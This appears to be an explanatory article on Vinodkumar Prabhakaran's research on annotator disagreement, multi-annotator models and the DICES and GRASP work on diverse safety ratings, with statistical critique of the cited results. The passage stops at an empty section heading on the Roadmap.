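# Vinodkumar Prabhakaran's influence on perspectivist NLP and pluralistic alignment research

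## Why Prabhakaran and his colleagues wanted every annotator's label kept

Software that detects abuse, measures sentiment or filters unsafe text usually learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, and those people often disagree. Researchers in perspectivist natural language processing (NLP) treat annotators' differing labels as potentially legitimate and keep them in data, models or evaluation. Researchers in a related field, pluralistic alignment, try to design AI systems that represent or serve people with differing values instead of following one averaged preference. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, a researcher at Google, has worked on both with several colleagues.

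Prabhakaran earned a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University in 2015, according to Google Research's profile *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, and then worked at Stanford. He now co-leads a Google team called Technology, AI, Society and Culture, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*. Four collaborators worked with him on annotator disagreement. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani had helped build a corpus of hate speech from the social network Gab, and Mark Díaz had led a 2018 study of age bias in sentiment analysis. Lora Aroyo had argued since 2013 that disagreement in crowdsourced labels carries information. Christopher Homan works on statistical methods for analysing the spread of annotators' answers to a single item.

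### How several judgements become one label

Annotators label examples that researchers use to train or test models. Researchers usually ask several annotators to label the same item, because any one of them may misread it or click the wrong button. They then aggregate the labels into one, most often by majority vote but sometimes by averaging or by asking an expert to decide. They call the result the "ground truth" or "gold label".

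Suppose five annotators judge whether the post "Grandpa has finally worked out how to send an email" is offensive. Three answer no and two answer yes. A majority vote gives the label "not offensive", the same result as if all five had answered no.

Whether the lost information matters depends on who the two dissenters are. If different people dissent on each post, with no pattern, the vote is probably removing mistakes. But suppose the same two people, both over 65, object to most jokes about old age. Their disagreement is then systematic, meaning it follows a pattern across items or people, and they will lose the vote whenever younger annotators outnumber them. Distinguishing these two cases requires annotator-level labels (the separate label each annotator gave), because the aggregate doesn't show who dissented.

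### Earlier doubts about a single truth

Such doubts predate the Google group's work. Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm argued in 2011 that for subjective tasks a real ground truth is neither attainable nor necessary. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, credits her with suggesting that "acceptable" may be a more useful notion than "right" and "wrong". Aroyo and Chris Welty proposed in 2013 to use disagreement among crowd workers instead of suppressing it. In a 2015 article they listed seven myths of annotation, including that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is always bad.

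The name "perspectivism" came from a separate group, Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Michael Fell, who set out the idea in a preprint in September 2021. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a conference version, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, in 2023. In their terms, weak perspectivism means collecting many labels for each item, even if the researchers later combine them into one, while strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels through the training or testing of a model. They apply both ideas to medicine as well as language, since doctors also disagree about what they see.

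Two months after that preprint, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) made an overlapping argument without using the word. Plank, who co-authored one of Basile's papers that year, writes that the two groups called for annotator-level labels independently.

### What the majority vote left out

In a six-page workshop paper, Prabhakaran and his colleagues asked whether majority labels represent all annotators about equally well, and whether they represent some social groups better than others. Earlier studies gave them reason to suspect group differences. Zeerak Waseem had found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically labelled hate speech differently from crowd workers, and Yiwei Luo, Dallas Card and Dan Jurafsky had linked annotators' political affiliation to their judgements of whether a stance was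 neutral.

The analysis covers eight yes-or-no tasks in three existing datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Individual labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (posts from Gab) | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | hateful or not |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | positive or negative |
| Emotion (comments from Reddit) | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise |

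The sentiment annotators had used a five-point scale, which the authors collapsed into two categories. They took the label chosen by at least half of an item's annotators as its majority label. They then compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same items.

Raw agreement would mislead here, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by accident. The authors therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If p_o is the observed share of items on which two sets of labels agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance given how often each label occurs, then

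κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If an annotator and the majority vote each label 20 of 100 posts as hateful, they would agree by chance on "hateful" for 4% of posts (0.2 × 0.2) and on "not hateful" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so p_e is 68%. If they actually agree on 80 posts, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. Despite the 80% match, the annotator labeled as hateful only 10 of the 20 posts that the majority did.

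Most annotators agreed about equally well with the majority labels for joy and, to some extent, sadness, but agreement was uneven elsewhere. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. In the sentiment data, more than 450 annotators, about a third of the pool, also had very low agreement with the majority.

A low score does not prove that the vote suppressed an annotator's point of view. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that careless labelling or a misunderstood task can also produce one, and they report no independent check for either. Rare labels also lower kappa. If an annotator and the majority each find disgust in 5% of comments, chance agreement is already 90.5%, so an annotator who matches the majority on 93% of comments scores only 0.26. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with a related statistic in their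 own labelling for *Who Annotates in NLP?*, where rare categories had high raw agreement but low or even negative chance-corrected scores. However, each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority in Prabhakaran and colleagues' design, which raises the scores when there are only three or four votes per item.

Carelessness is a less likely explanation for disagreement in a radiology study that Cabitza and colleagues cite. Thirteen specialists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of cases.

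There is less evidence about social groups, because only the sentiment dataset included the annotators' own descriptions of their backgrounds. Prabhakaran and his colleagues dropped groups with fewer than 50 members and tested race, gender and political affiliation separately, using analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce. Average kappa differed significantly by race (p = 0.02). White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, and a follow-up comparison of those two groups gave p = 0.03. The differences between political moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant, nor was the difference between men and women.

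The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviations within the two groups, 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. The individual scores are also imprecise, because the sentiment annotators gave 40 labels each on average. With chance agreement at 50%, changing three of those labels would move a person's kappa by 0.15.

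The test itself also has problems. Running three tests calls for a stricter threshold than 0.05, and the result for race narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.017 set by the common Bonferroni correction. The published degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, but the dataset had 1,481 annotators, and the authors do not explain the mismatch. The paper gives fairly good evidence that majority labels fit some individuals much worse than others, but only weak evidence that race accounts for much of the difference.

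### What the authors asked dataset makers to release

Prabhakaran and colleagues sorted existing practice into four levels of detail. Applied to the post about Grandpa, they look like this:

| What the dataset contains | What a user learns about the post |
|---|---|
| Aggregate label only | "Not offensive" |
| Distribution of labels | 40% said offensive, 60% said not |
| Anonymous annotator-level labels | Annotators 4 and 5 said offensive, and their labels on other posts are available too |
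| Annotator-level labels with background information | The same, plus the fact that annotators 4 and 5 are over 65 |

Dataset makers most often released only the aggregate label for each item. A distribution of labels at least shows which items people disagreed about, but not whether the same people dissented each time. Some dataset makers were already starting to release more detail. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released label distributions with a 2018 dataset and anonymous individual labels with a 2019 one.

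Prabhakaran and his colleagues recommended that dataset makers release annotator-level labels, preferably in anonymous form, and let users decide whether and how to aggregate them. Dataset makers should also include annotators' socio-demographic information "when viable to do so responsibly", and use a standard form such as a datasheet or data statement to document how they recruited and selected annotators, how they assigned items to them and what they did to make the pool diverse.

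The condition on demographic information matters in practice. The sentiment dataset had one non-binary annotator and two Middle Eastern annotators, so anyone who knew that such a person had taken part might be able to identify their answers, even with the name removed. Whether demographic categories are a sound way to capture a perspective is a separate dispute.

The case for annotator-level labels rested on their use in training models as well as on fairness. Researchers, including Prabhakaran in 2012, had already used disagreement between annotators to train better models. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran had just built a multi-annotator model, which predicts each annotator's label separately.

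One objection to keeping every label is that some projects want a single answer. A company that trains a filter to enforce a written policy needs labels that follow the policy, not the annotators' own views. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues called such annotation "prescriptive" and annotation that records people's own views "descriptive". Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, accept a single label for prescriptive datasets and call it counterproductive for descriptive ones. Still, the objection counts more against using individual labels in a prescriptive project than against releasing them, since anyone can compute a majority from individual labels, but not the reverse.

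### Whether release practice has changed

Individual labels have become easier to obtain, though researchers were releasing them well before 2021. Plank's 2022 list of public datasets with unaggregated labels has 30 entries, 21 of which cite papers from 2020 or earlier. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues assembled 46 English datasets with individual annotators' ratings, including the sentiment and Gab data from the 2021 analysis.

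Background information about annotators remains much scarcer than individual labels. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, describe the 2021 recommendations as "a first step towards transparency" and set them beside similar ones from Basile's group. All 21 datasets they list have individual labels, but only seven include any information about the annotators, and some of those give just one attribute, such as gender or religious belief. Some datasets do provide more detail. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarised labels, uses four that describe each annotator. Two come from Aroyo, Prabhakaran and their colleagues, and one of the others has more than 100,000 comments and ten background attributes.

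The argument for keeping disagreement is perhaps strongest for hate speech, where practice is mixed. Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 78 reported no annotator demographics. Most still reduced the labels to one per item, 48 of them by simple majority, while nine excluded items on which annotators disagreed. Many of these datasets predate the 2021 paper, so the counts don't measure recent practice.

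Kunilovskaya and colleagues come closer to measuring change. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main NLP venues, after checking that it matched human coders about as well as the coders matched each other.

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper reports annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Paper reports annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
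| Annotation guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Disagreement resolved by majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Disagreement kept as a distribution of labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Documentation has improved considerably, though reporting of age and gender started from a very low base, while the treatment of disagreement has hardly changed. These figures are an imperfect test of the 2021 recommendations. The demographic figures may overstate how far they were followed, because a paper can report that half its annotators were women without releasing each annotator's gender alongside their labels. The last row may understate it, because it leaves out projects that released individual labels and never tried to resolve the disagreements among them.

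The audit does not link the improvement to Prabhakaran's paper. Overall reporting scores rose steadily between 2018 and 2021, before dataset makers could have acted on the paper. They rose more slowly after 2022, when the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation.

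## A model that predicts each annotator separately, and what was built on it

Individual labels are useful for training only if a model can learn from annotators who disagree. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each annotator's label for a text, and took any vote over those predictions afterwards.

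They also gave a technical reason to avoid majority labels, besides the loss of minority views. Suppose two different groups of annotators each label a post, and both posts contain the same insult. If most of the first group find the insult hateful and most of the second group don't, a model trained on the majority labels receives contradictory examples, even if every annotator has been consistent.

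### One text encoder, many small classifiers

The training data form a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Most cells are empty, because nobody labels everything. In the hate-speech data from Gab, the 18 annotators filled only about 17% of the cells. A small piece of such a table might look like this:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
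| Post A | hate | | not hate | hate |
| Post B | | not hate | not hate | not hate |

The model uses a text encoder, a version of the language model BERT, to turn each post into a list of 768 numbers. The encoder is the same for all annotators, but each annotator has a separate small classifier, often called a "head", which uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the annotator would label the post as hate.

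During training, the model's total error (its "loss") is a sum over the labels that exist:

L = Σ_i Σ_(j ∈ A_i) ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i))

Here A_i is the set of annotators who labelled text i, y_ij is annotator j's label, and p_j(x_i) is the prediction of annotator j's classifier. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the label the annotator gave. For Post A, only classifiers 1, 3 and 4 contribute to the loss, so classifier 2 is not updated directly. But the encoder is trained on all three labels, so predictions of annotator 2's labels can still improve.

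For a new post, all 18 classifiers make a prediction. If an application needs one answer, it can take the majority of the 18.

The paper calls this the multi-task version and compares it with two others. The ensemble trains a complete copy of BERT for each annotator, using only that person's labels. The multi-label version shares the encoder, as the multi-task version does, but has a single output layer with one output per annotator. As described, the multi-task and multi-label versions are nearly the same model, because a single layer also has separate weights for each output. Any difference between their scores may come from details of training.

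Researchers had predicted each annotator's labels separately before Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did. Xu and Jurgens's survey of more than 110 papers, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), traces the approach to 2013 work by Trevor Cohn and Lucia Specia and lists two neural versions from 2018. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, who also cite Cohn and Specia, used the approach with a pre-trained language model on several subjective tasks and treated the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

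### Better on hate speech, unclear on emotion

Each version was scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). The absolute scores are now of historical interest, but the comparison between methods still matters.

| Training method | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
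|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 57.32 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
| Ensemble | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 minutes |
| Multi-label | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 minutes |
| Multi-task | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 minutes |

The ensemble probably did badly because some of its 18 models had few examples to learn from. The multi-task version avoided this problem and took only 1.8 minutes longer to train than the majority-label model.

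The multi-task model's advantage came from fewer false alarms. Its precision was 59.0%, up from the majority-label model's 49.5%, but its recall was 60.0%, down from 68.8%, so it missed more hateful posts. The two models labeled 1,945 posts differently, and the multi-task model was right on about 65% of them. Most often, the majority-label model had wrongly flagged a post, typically one that contained a slur or the name of a social group. Moderators who worry more about missed hate speech than false alarms might still prefer the majority-label model. The paper doesn't report whether a stricter threshold for flagging would have given that model a similar balance of precision and recall.

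The emotion results, on Reddit comments, are less favourable. The table gives F1 on majority labels, first with all 82 annotators and then with the 53 who each gave more than 1,000 labels.

| Emotion | All: majority labels only | All: multi-task | Busiest 53: majority labels only | Busiest 53: multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.38 | 39.01 | 41.95 | 42.75 |
| Disgust | 38.79 | 38.31 | 37.72 | 35.77 |
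| Fear | 58.96 | 54.97 | 57.68 | 58.58 |
| Joy | 47.80 | 49.53 | 47.45 | 46.26 |
| Sadness | 49.22 | 50.36 | 47.55 | 48.00 |
| Surprise | 40.96 | 38.97 | 39.44 | 40.22 |

The multi-task model scored higher on two of six emotions with all annotators included, and on four of six with only the busiest annotators. Even with the busiest annotators, the average scores were almost identical, at 45.3 for both methods.

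The abstract describes performance on the seven tasks as "same or better" than training on majority labels. The tables support "better" for hate speech. The six emotion results are too noisy to show whether performance was the same, better or worse, because the scores varied by between one and six points across only five runs. Such a test could easily miss a real difference of two or three points in either direction.

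### Predicted disagreement as a measure of doubt

Separate predictions also show how divided the annotators would probably be. If p is the share of classifiers that predict "hate", the variance of their votes is

p(1 − p)

If 6 of 18 classifiers predict "hate", p is 1/3 and the variance is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222. The variance would be 0 if they all agreed and 0.25 if they split nine to nine.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues checked this measure against the variance of the real annotators' labels and compared it with two standard estimates of a model's uncertainty. One is the probability the model assigns to the majority label, and the other is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to see how much the answer changes. The classifiers' votes tracked real disagreement more closely than these estimates on hate speech and on every emotion except joy, where they did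 worse only when all 82 annotators were included. But a model the researchers trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well on hate speech, with a correlation of 0.47, so someone who only wants to know which posts are divisive may not need a classifier for each annotator.

The paper proposed sending posts to human moderators when the model was uncertain about them. On the hate-speech data, the variance among the classifiers' predictions averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got it right, so this would catch many mistakes. It would miss the small but significant number of errors on which nearly all the classifiers agreed.

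A second proposal is riskier. The paper says that an uncertain "not hate" prediction is "very likely" to be wrong, and suggests that a system could automatically change it to "hate". Missed hateful posts did have a higher average variance (0.141) than correctly cleared posts (0.040). But the published precision and recall imply that correctly cleared posts outnumbered missed ones by about 23 to 1. If even 5% of the correctly cleared posts had high variance, they would outnumber all the missed ones. A moderator could tell the two apart, but an automatic rule would flag many harmless posts.

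### Redesigns for annotators with few labels

Each annotator's classifier needs enough of that person's labels to train on. In the emotion data, 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. Some annotators had never marked a particular emotion as present, so their classifiers had no positive examples of it. The paper also raises concerns about the computation needed for datasets with thousands of annotators. However, 8,000 yes-or-no classifiers would add about 12 million weights to BERT's 110 million, so the number of weights is not the main obstacle.

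One remedy they suggest is to use only the best-performing classifiers for the final prediction. But they warn in their ethics section that selecting the classifiers that best match the majority could exclude minority views even more than ordinary voting does.

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) kept the separate classifiers but changed how researchers collect the labels. It used active learning, in which the model selects what people label next, and had the model select both the text and the annotator. In simulations on the Gab data and on tweets about Brexit, performance levelled off after about 30% of the labels. A strategy that selected texts by the variance of the classifiers' votes reached an F1 of 52.3 at that point, compared with 55.8 with all the labels.

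Their experiments are also a partial check on the original results. Separate classifiers predicted majority labels about as well as the best single-classifier methods, and predicted the amount of disagreement much better. The design therefore seems better supported as a measure of disagreement than as a more accurate classifier.

In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) compared their model, AART, mainly with the multi-task model. AART replaces that model's per-annotator classifiers with a single shared one. It learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each annotator, adds it to the text's embedding, and passes the sum to the shared classifier. They measured F1 on individual labels both averaged over annotators, which counts each person equally, and pooled over all labels, which gives more weight to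 annotators who labeled more texts.

| Dataset | Measure | Majority labels only | Multi-task | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Average over annotators | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| | Pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | Average over annotators | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| | Pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets | Average over annotators | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| | Pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

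When each annotator counts equally, the multi-task model, which was meant to preserve individual views, did worse than a model that ignores individuals. Only the gap on offensive tweets is clearly larger than the noise. The result fits Mokhberian and colleagues' explanation that the classifiers for annotators who gave few labels remain under-trained.

AART's higher scores may come at a price. If the shared classifier is a single linear layer with weights w and offset b, as the paper's description suggests, then the score for text e and annotator f is

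w · (e + f) + b = (w · e + b) + w · f

The last term is the same for every text, so it can only make an annotator stricter or more lenient overall, like a personal threshold. It can't represent someone who objects to jokes about old age but tolerates other insults, a pattern that a separate classifier could learn given enough labels.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had suggested a different solution, which was to train one classifier for each group of like-minded annotators. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They computed agreement between every pair of annotators, grouped those who tended to agree, and took a majority label within each group. For Nigerian Pidgin tweets, this reduced 11 annotators to three groups. They then trained ensemble, multi-label and multi-task models on the group labels instead of individual labels.

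The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but many had no more annotators than labels per text, so grouping made no difference. Grouping raised the multi-task score in 11 of the 15 direct comparisons and lowered it in four. The three largest gains, of 19 to 37 points, come from sentiment datasets on which the models of individuals had scored 33 or lower. The majority-label model also did badly on two of these. On Mozambican Portuguese it scored 26.5, the score a program would get by always answering "neutral". This suggests some of the weaker models had barely learned the task, which would inflate the benefit of grouping.

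Belay and colleagues also evaluate the final vote against the original majority label, so their results provide little evidence about whether grouping preserves minority opinions. A lone dissenter within a group is still outvoted. Their argument about computing requirements applies mainly to the ensemble, since the multi-task version never needed a full model for each person. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues had extended the multi-task model in 2023 by adding demographic information.

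### People who were not in the training data

The multi-task model has no classifier for a new annotator. It can predict how its 18 annotators would label an item, but Wang and Plank note that it is still an open question whether these predictions match disagreement in another group of people.

Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEVAL*, built an evaluation framework around this problem. They separate the annotators who supply the training labels from the users on whom they test a model, and in some versions the model gets a few labels from each test user. They don't run the multi-task model, but they cite the paper as evidence that modelling annotators can improve hate-speech detection. They also cite it as an example of the assumption they want to drop, that a model has training labels from everyone it is tested on. For the point that aggregation can disadvantage some groups, they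 cite Prabhakaran and his colleagues' earlier paper on annotator-level labels.

Lo and colleagues' results show how hard it is to adapt a model to new people. In one test, they gave a model each person's ID and a few labels from the test users, then had it predict those users' labels for unfamiliar texts. Its F1 was about the same as that of a model without IDs on two yes-or-no datasets and lower on two others, at 0.534 compared with 0.555 for irony and 0.512 compared with 0.567 for abusive tweets about Brexit. It was higher on a fifth dataset, of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, at 0.434 compared with 0.340.

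Other papers make less use of the multi-task work. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) lists it among earlier methods. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) has an overview diagram inspired by the multi-task paper, but its method trains on the spread of labels for each text and has no separate classifier for each annotator. Xu and Jurgens mention the model in one line of their account of methods that treat each annotator as a separate task. They consider embeddings better suited to thousands of annotators with few labels each, and do not cite the paper on annotator-level labels.

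Newer methods have partly replaced the multi-task model as a baseline. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025), Daniil Ignatev, Denis Paperno and Massimo Poesio compare their design with two embedding models, one of them AART, and a majority-label model. They caution that the majority-label model can still perform better on texts where most annotators agree.

### Who the models predict badly

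Researchers were still testing the multi-task model in 2026, when Lowmanstone and colleagues included it as one of six families of methods in a study of 46 datasets. They modified it to keep the version that did best on held-out data during training, and tried it with five text encoders. They then examined whether prediction errors were larger for annotators who often disagree with others, and for those who had labelled fewer texts.

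Predictions were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more than others in the same dataset. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the average squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a yes-or-no task with yes-or-no predictions, this would mean 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of methods.

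Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards people with popular opinions. That would be a serious problem for methods meant to protect unpopular opinions. But some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, as with low agreement in the 2021 analysis, and no model can predict random answers. The study does not separate careless annotators from those with consistent minority views. Only errors on the second group would show that the models fail to learn a perspective.

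The number of labels had no statistically significant effect. This is compatible with Mokhberian and colleagues' finding about under-trained classifiers, because Lowmanstone and colleagues estimated one average effect across all six families, several of which share information between annotators and so depend less on any one person's labels. They also gave more weight to annotators with more test labels, whose scores are more reliable, so the people with the fewest labels had the least influence on the estimate.

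## Safety ratings from diverse annotators and their use in pluralistic alignment

The datasets behind the 2021 analysis and the multi-annotator model averaged only three or four labels per text. That is enough to show that two people disagreed, but not whether a social group tends to see a text differently. To study such group differences, the Google group released *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety; Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from nearly 300 people, along with each person's background. Prabhakaran was one of its eight authors.

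### How the group collected the ratings

The conversations came from a pool of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had at most five turns, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply. The researchers drew two samples, one for comparing countries and one for comparing groups within the US.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
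|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Conversations per annotator | a subset | all 350 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

The plan for the smaller set was to recruit equal numbers of people from 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). The final pool of 104 was fairly even by ethnicity, with 21 to 25 people in each of the four groups and 13 who described themselves as multiracial. It was less even by age, with 49 people from Gen Z.

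The safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". Under this rule, a third of the ratings in DICES-350 were "unsafe" and just over 60% "safe".

The rule magnifies small mistakes. If an annotator wrongly clicked "yes" on a random 1% of questions, about 15% of the conversations they considered safe would count as unsafe (1 − 0.99^16). The rule also treats two people as agreeing when one objected to a political remark and the other to medical advice, although the dataset includes the answers to each question.

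In-house safety experts also labelled the smaller set, and they disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of conversations. The experts were usually stricter. On 30% of all conversations, they chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe", and they did the reverse on only 4%. The experts write the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy more than public opinion, and the disagreement doesn't show that the annotators were wrong.

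### What 104 ratings can settle

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. If 40% of a population would call a reply unsafe, a random panel of five would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 32% of the time, while a panel of 104 would do so less than 2% of the time. Researchers can also repeatedly draw small panels from the 104 annotators to see how often a project of ordinary size would have produced a different label.

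Group comparisons need even more ratings, because five annotators can't include someone from each of 12 groups. Everyone in DICES-350 rated the same conversations, so a difference between groups can't result from one group seeing worse replies.

Collecting more ratings from each person doesn't make the pool of annotators more representative. The 3,150 overall ratings from Asian women in the pool reflect the views of only nine people.

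Collecting more ratings also does not show why someone dissented. The researchers removed annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but these checks would not catch someone who worked slowly and misunderstood a question. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from annotator error, poor task design and low-quality items.

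### Measuring whether a group shares a perspective

Once these ratings were available, *GRASP* (Group Associations in Perspectives; Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to test whether people in a group agree with each other more than with everyone else.

Their main measure of agreement within a group is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators:

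α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For agreement across groups they use a version of the same calculation in which each pair consists of one member and one outsider. The group association index (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Suppose annotators over 65 have an agreement of 0.24 with each other and 0.20 with younger annotators. Their GAI is 0.24 / 0.20, or 1.2. A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement, and a value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other. The index doesn't show how much agreement there is overall, because agreements of 0.90 and 0.75 would also give 1.2.

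A small group could get a high GAI by chance. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but 350 ratings from one person are not independent. The researchers therefore used a permutation test. They kept each annotator's ratings together and repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators at random, recalculating the statistic each time. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles gave a result more extreme than the real one, the p-value would be 0.012.

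As published, the formula counts only the shuffles that are more extreme than the observed result in the same direction. At a threshold of 0.05, a group with no real difference therefore has about a 10% chance of appearing significant, because its result could be either unusually high or unusually low.

Testing many groups also produces false positives, so the paper reports which results remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This correction is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted findings are false. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. If only one of 20 results passes, for example, its p-value must be no greater than 0.0025.

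### Results for safety and offensiveness

The researchers applied GRASP to DICES-350 and to D3, a collection of 4,554 social media comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Mostafazadeh Davani led the work on D3. The table shows some of the intersectional groups (groups defined by two or more attributes) with significant results. "Sinosphere" is the paper's name for the Chinese cultural sphere.

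| Dataset | Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| | Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| | Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| | White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| | Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |
| D3 | Sinosphere, over 50 | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.225 |
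| | Western Europe, 18–30 | 259 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 1.402 |
| | Sinosphere, 30–50 | 228 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.405 |

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own, and among the ethnic groups only Latine annotators had a significant GAI (1.139). White men and White women differed from the rest in opposite directions, so comparing annotators by race alone would hide this. An earlier analysis of safety ratings led by Homan also found differences for combinations of race and gender but not for either alone.

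Most of the GAI results for DICES-350 lost significance after the correction, but the result for White men remained significant. The null result for age needs rechecking because the groups in GRASP's table of annotators add up to 42 people in the oldest generation, while DICES recruited only 31.

The D3 results are stronger, as might be expected with 40 times as many annotators. Six of the eight world regions had a GAI significantly above 1, and three of them (North America, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe) remained significant after the correction. Age mattered too, but men and women again did not differ significantly.

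The 41 annotators who identified as neither men nor women had the second-highest GAI in D3, 2.172. The paper concludes that projects should prioritize recruiting such annotators. However, each D3 annotator labelled only about 35 of the 4,554 comments. If the 41 were spread randomly over the batches, only about six pairs of them would have labelled the same comments, which is very little evidence of agreement within the group.

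A group can also have a high GAI without having a distinctive point of view. Suppose everyone holds the same opinions, but one group answers wrongly at random 10% of the time and everyone else does so 20% of the time. If half the items are truly unsafe, chance-corrected agreement is 0.64 within the more careful group and 0.48 between the groups. The more careful group's GAI is 1.33, and the other group's is 0.75. A permutation test could find both values significant, because the groups do differ, but only in how carefully they answer.

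The cross-group figures help separate these explanations. A group with its own perspective should agree with outsiders less than usual, but Latine women in DICES-350 agreed with outsiders significantly more than shuffled groups did. Asian women and White women had unusually low agreement within their own groups and with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that these groups contain subgroups with different views, but less consistent answers would produce the same pattern. White men and older Sinosphere annotators fit the idea of a shared perspective better, since they agreed well among themselves but not especially well with others. The paper attributes the White men's agreement to their preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

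The choice of agreement measure also affects which group appears to agree most. In the DICES paper, Latine annotators agreed most by a chance-corrected measure, while White annotators agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. GRASP allows either measure, so a project should choose one before looking at the results.

To help projects decide whom to recruit, the framework takes the highest GAI for each demographic attribute or combination. For DICES-350, the highest GAI is 1.262 for race and gender together and 1.139 for race alone, which favours the combination. But the maximum of many small groups tends to be higher than the maximum of a few large ones even when group membership has no effect on ratings, so the method tends to favour finer combinations.

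### How the Roadmap took up the idea

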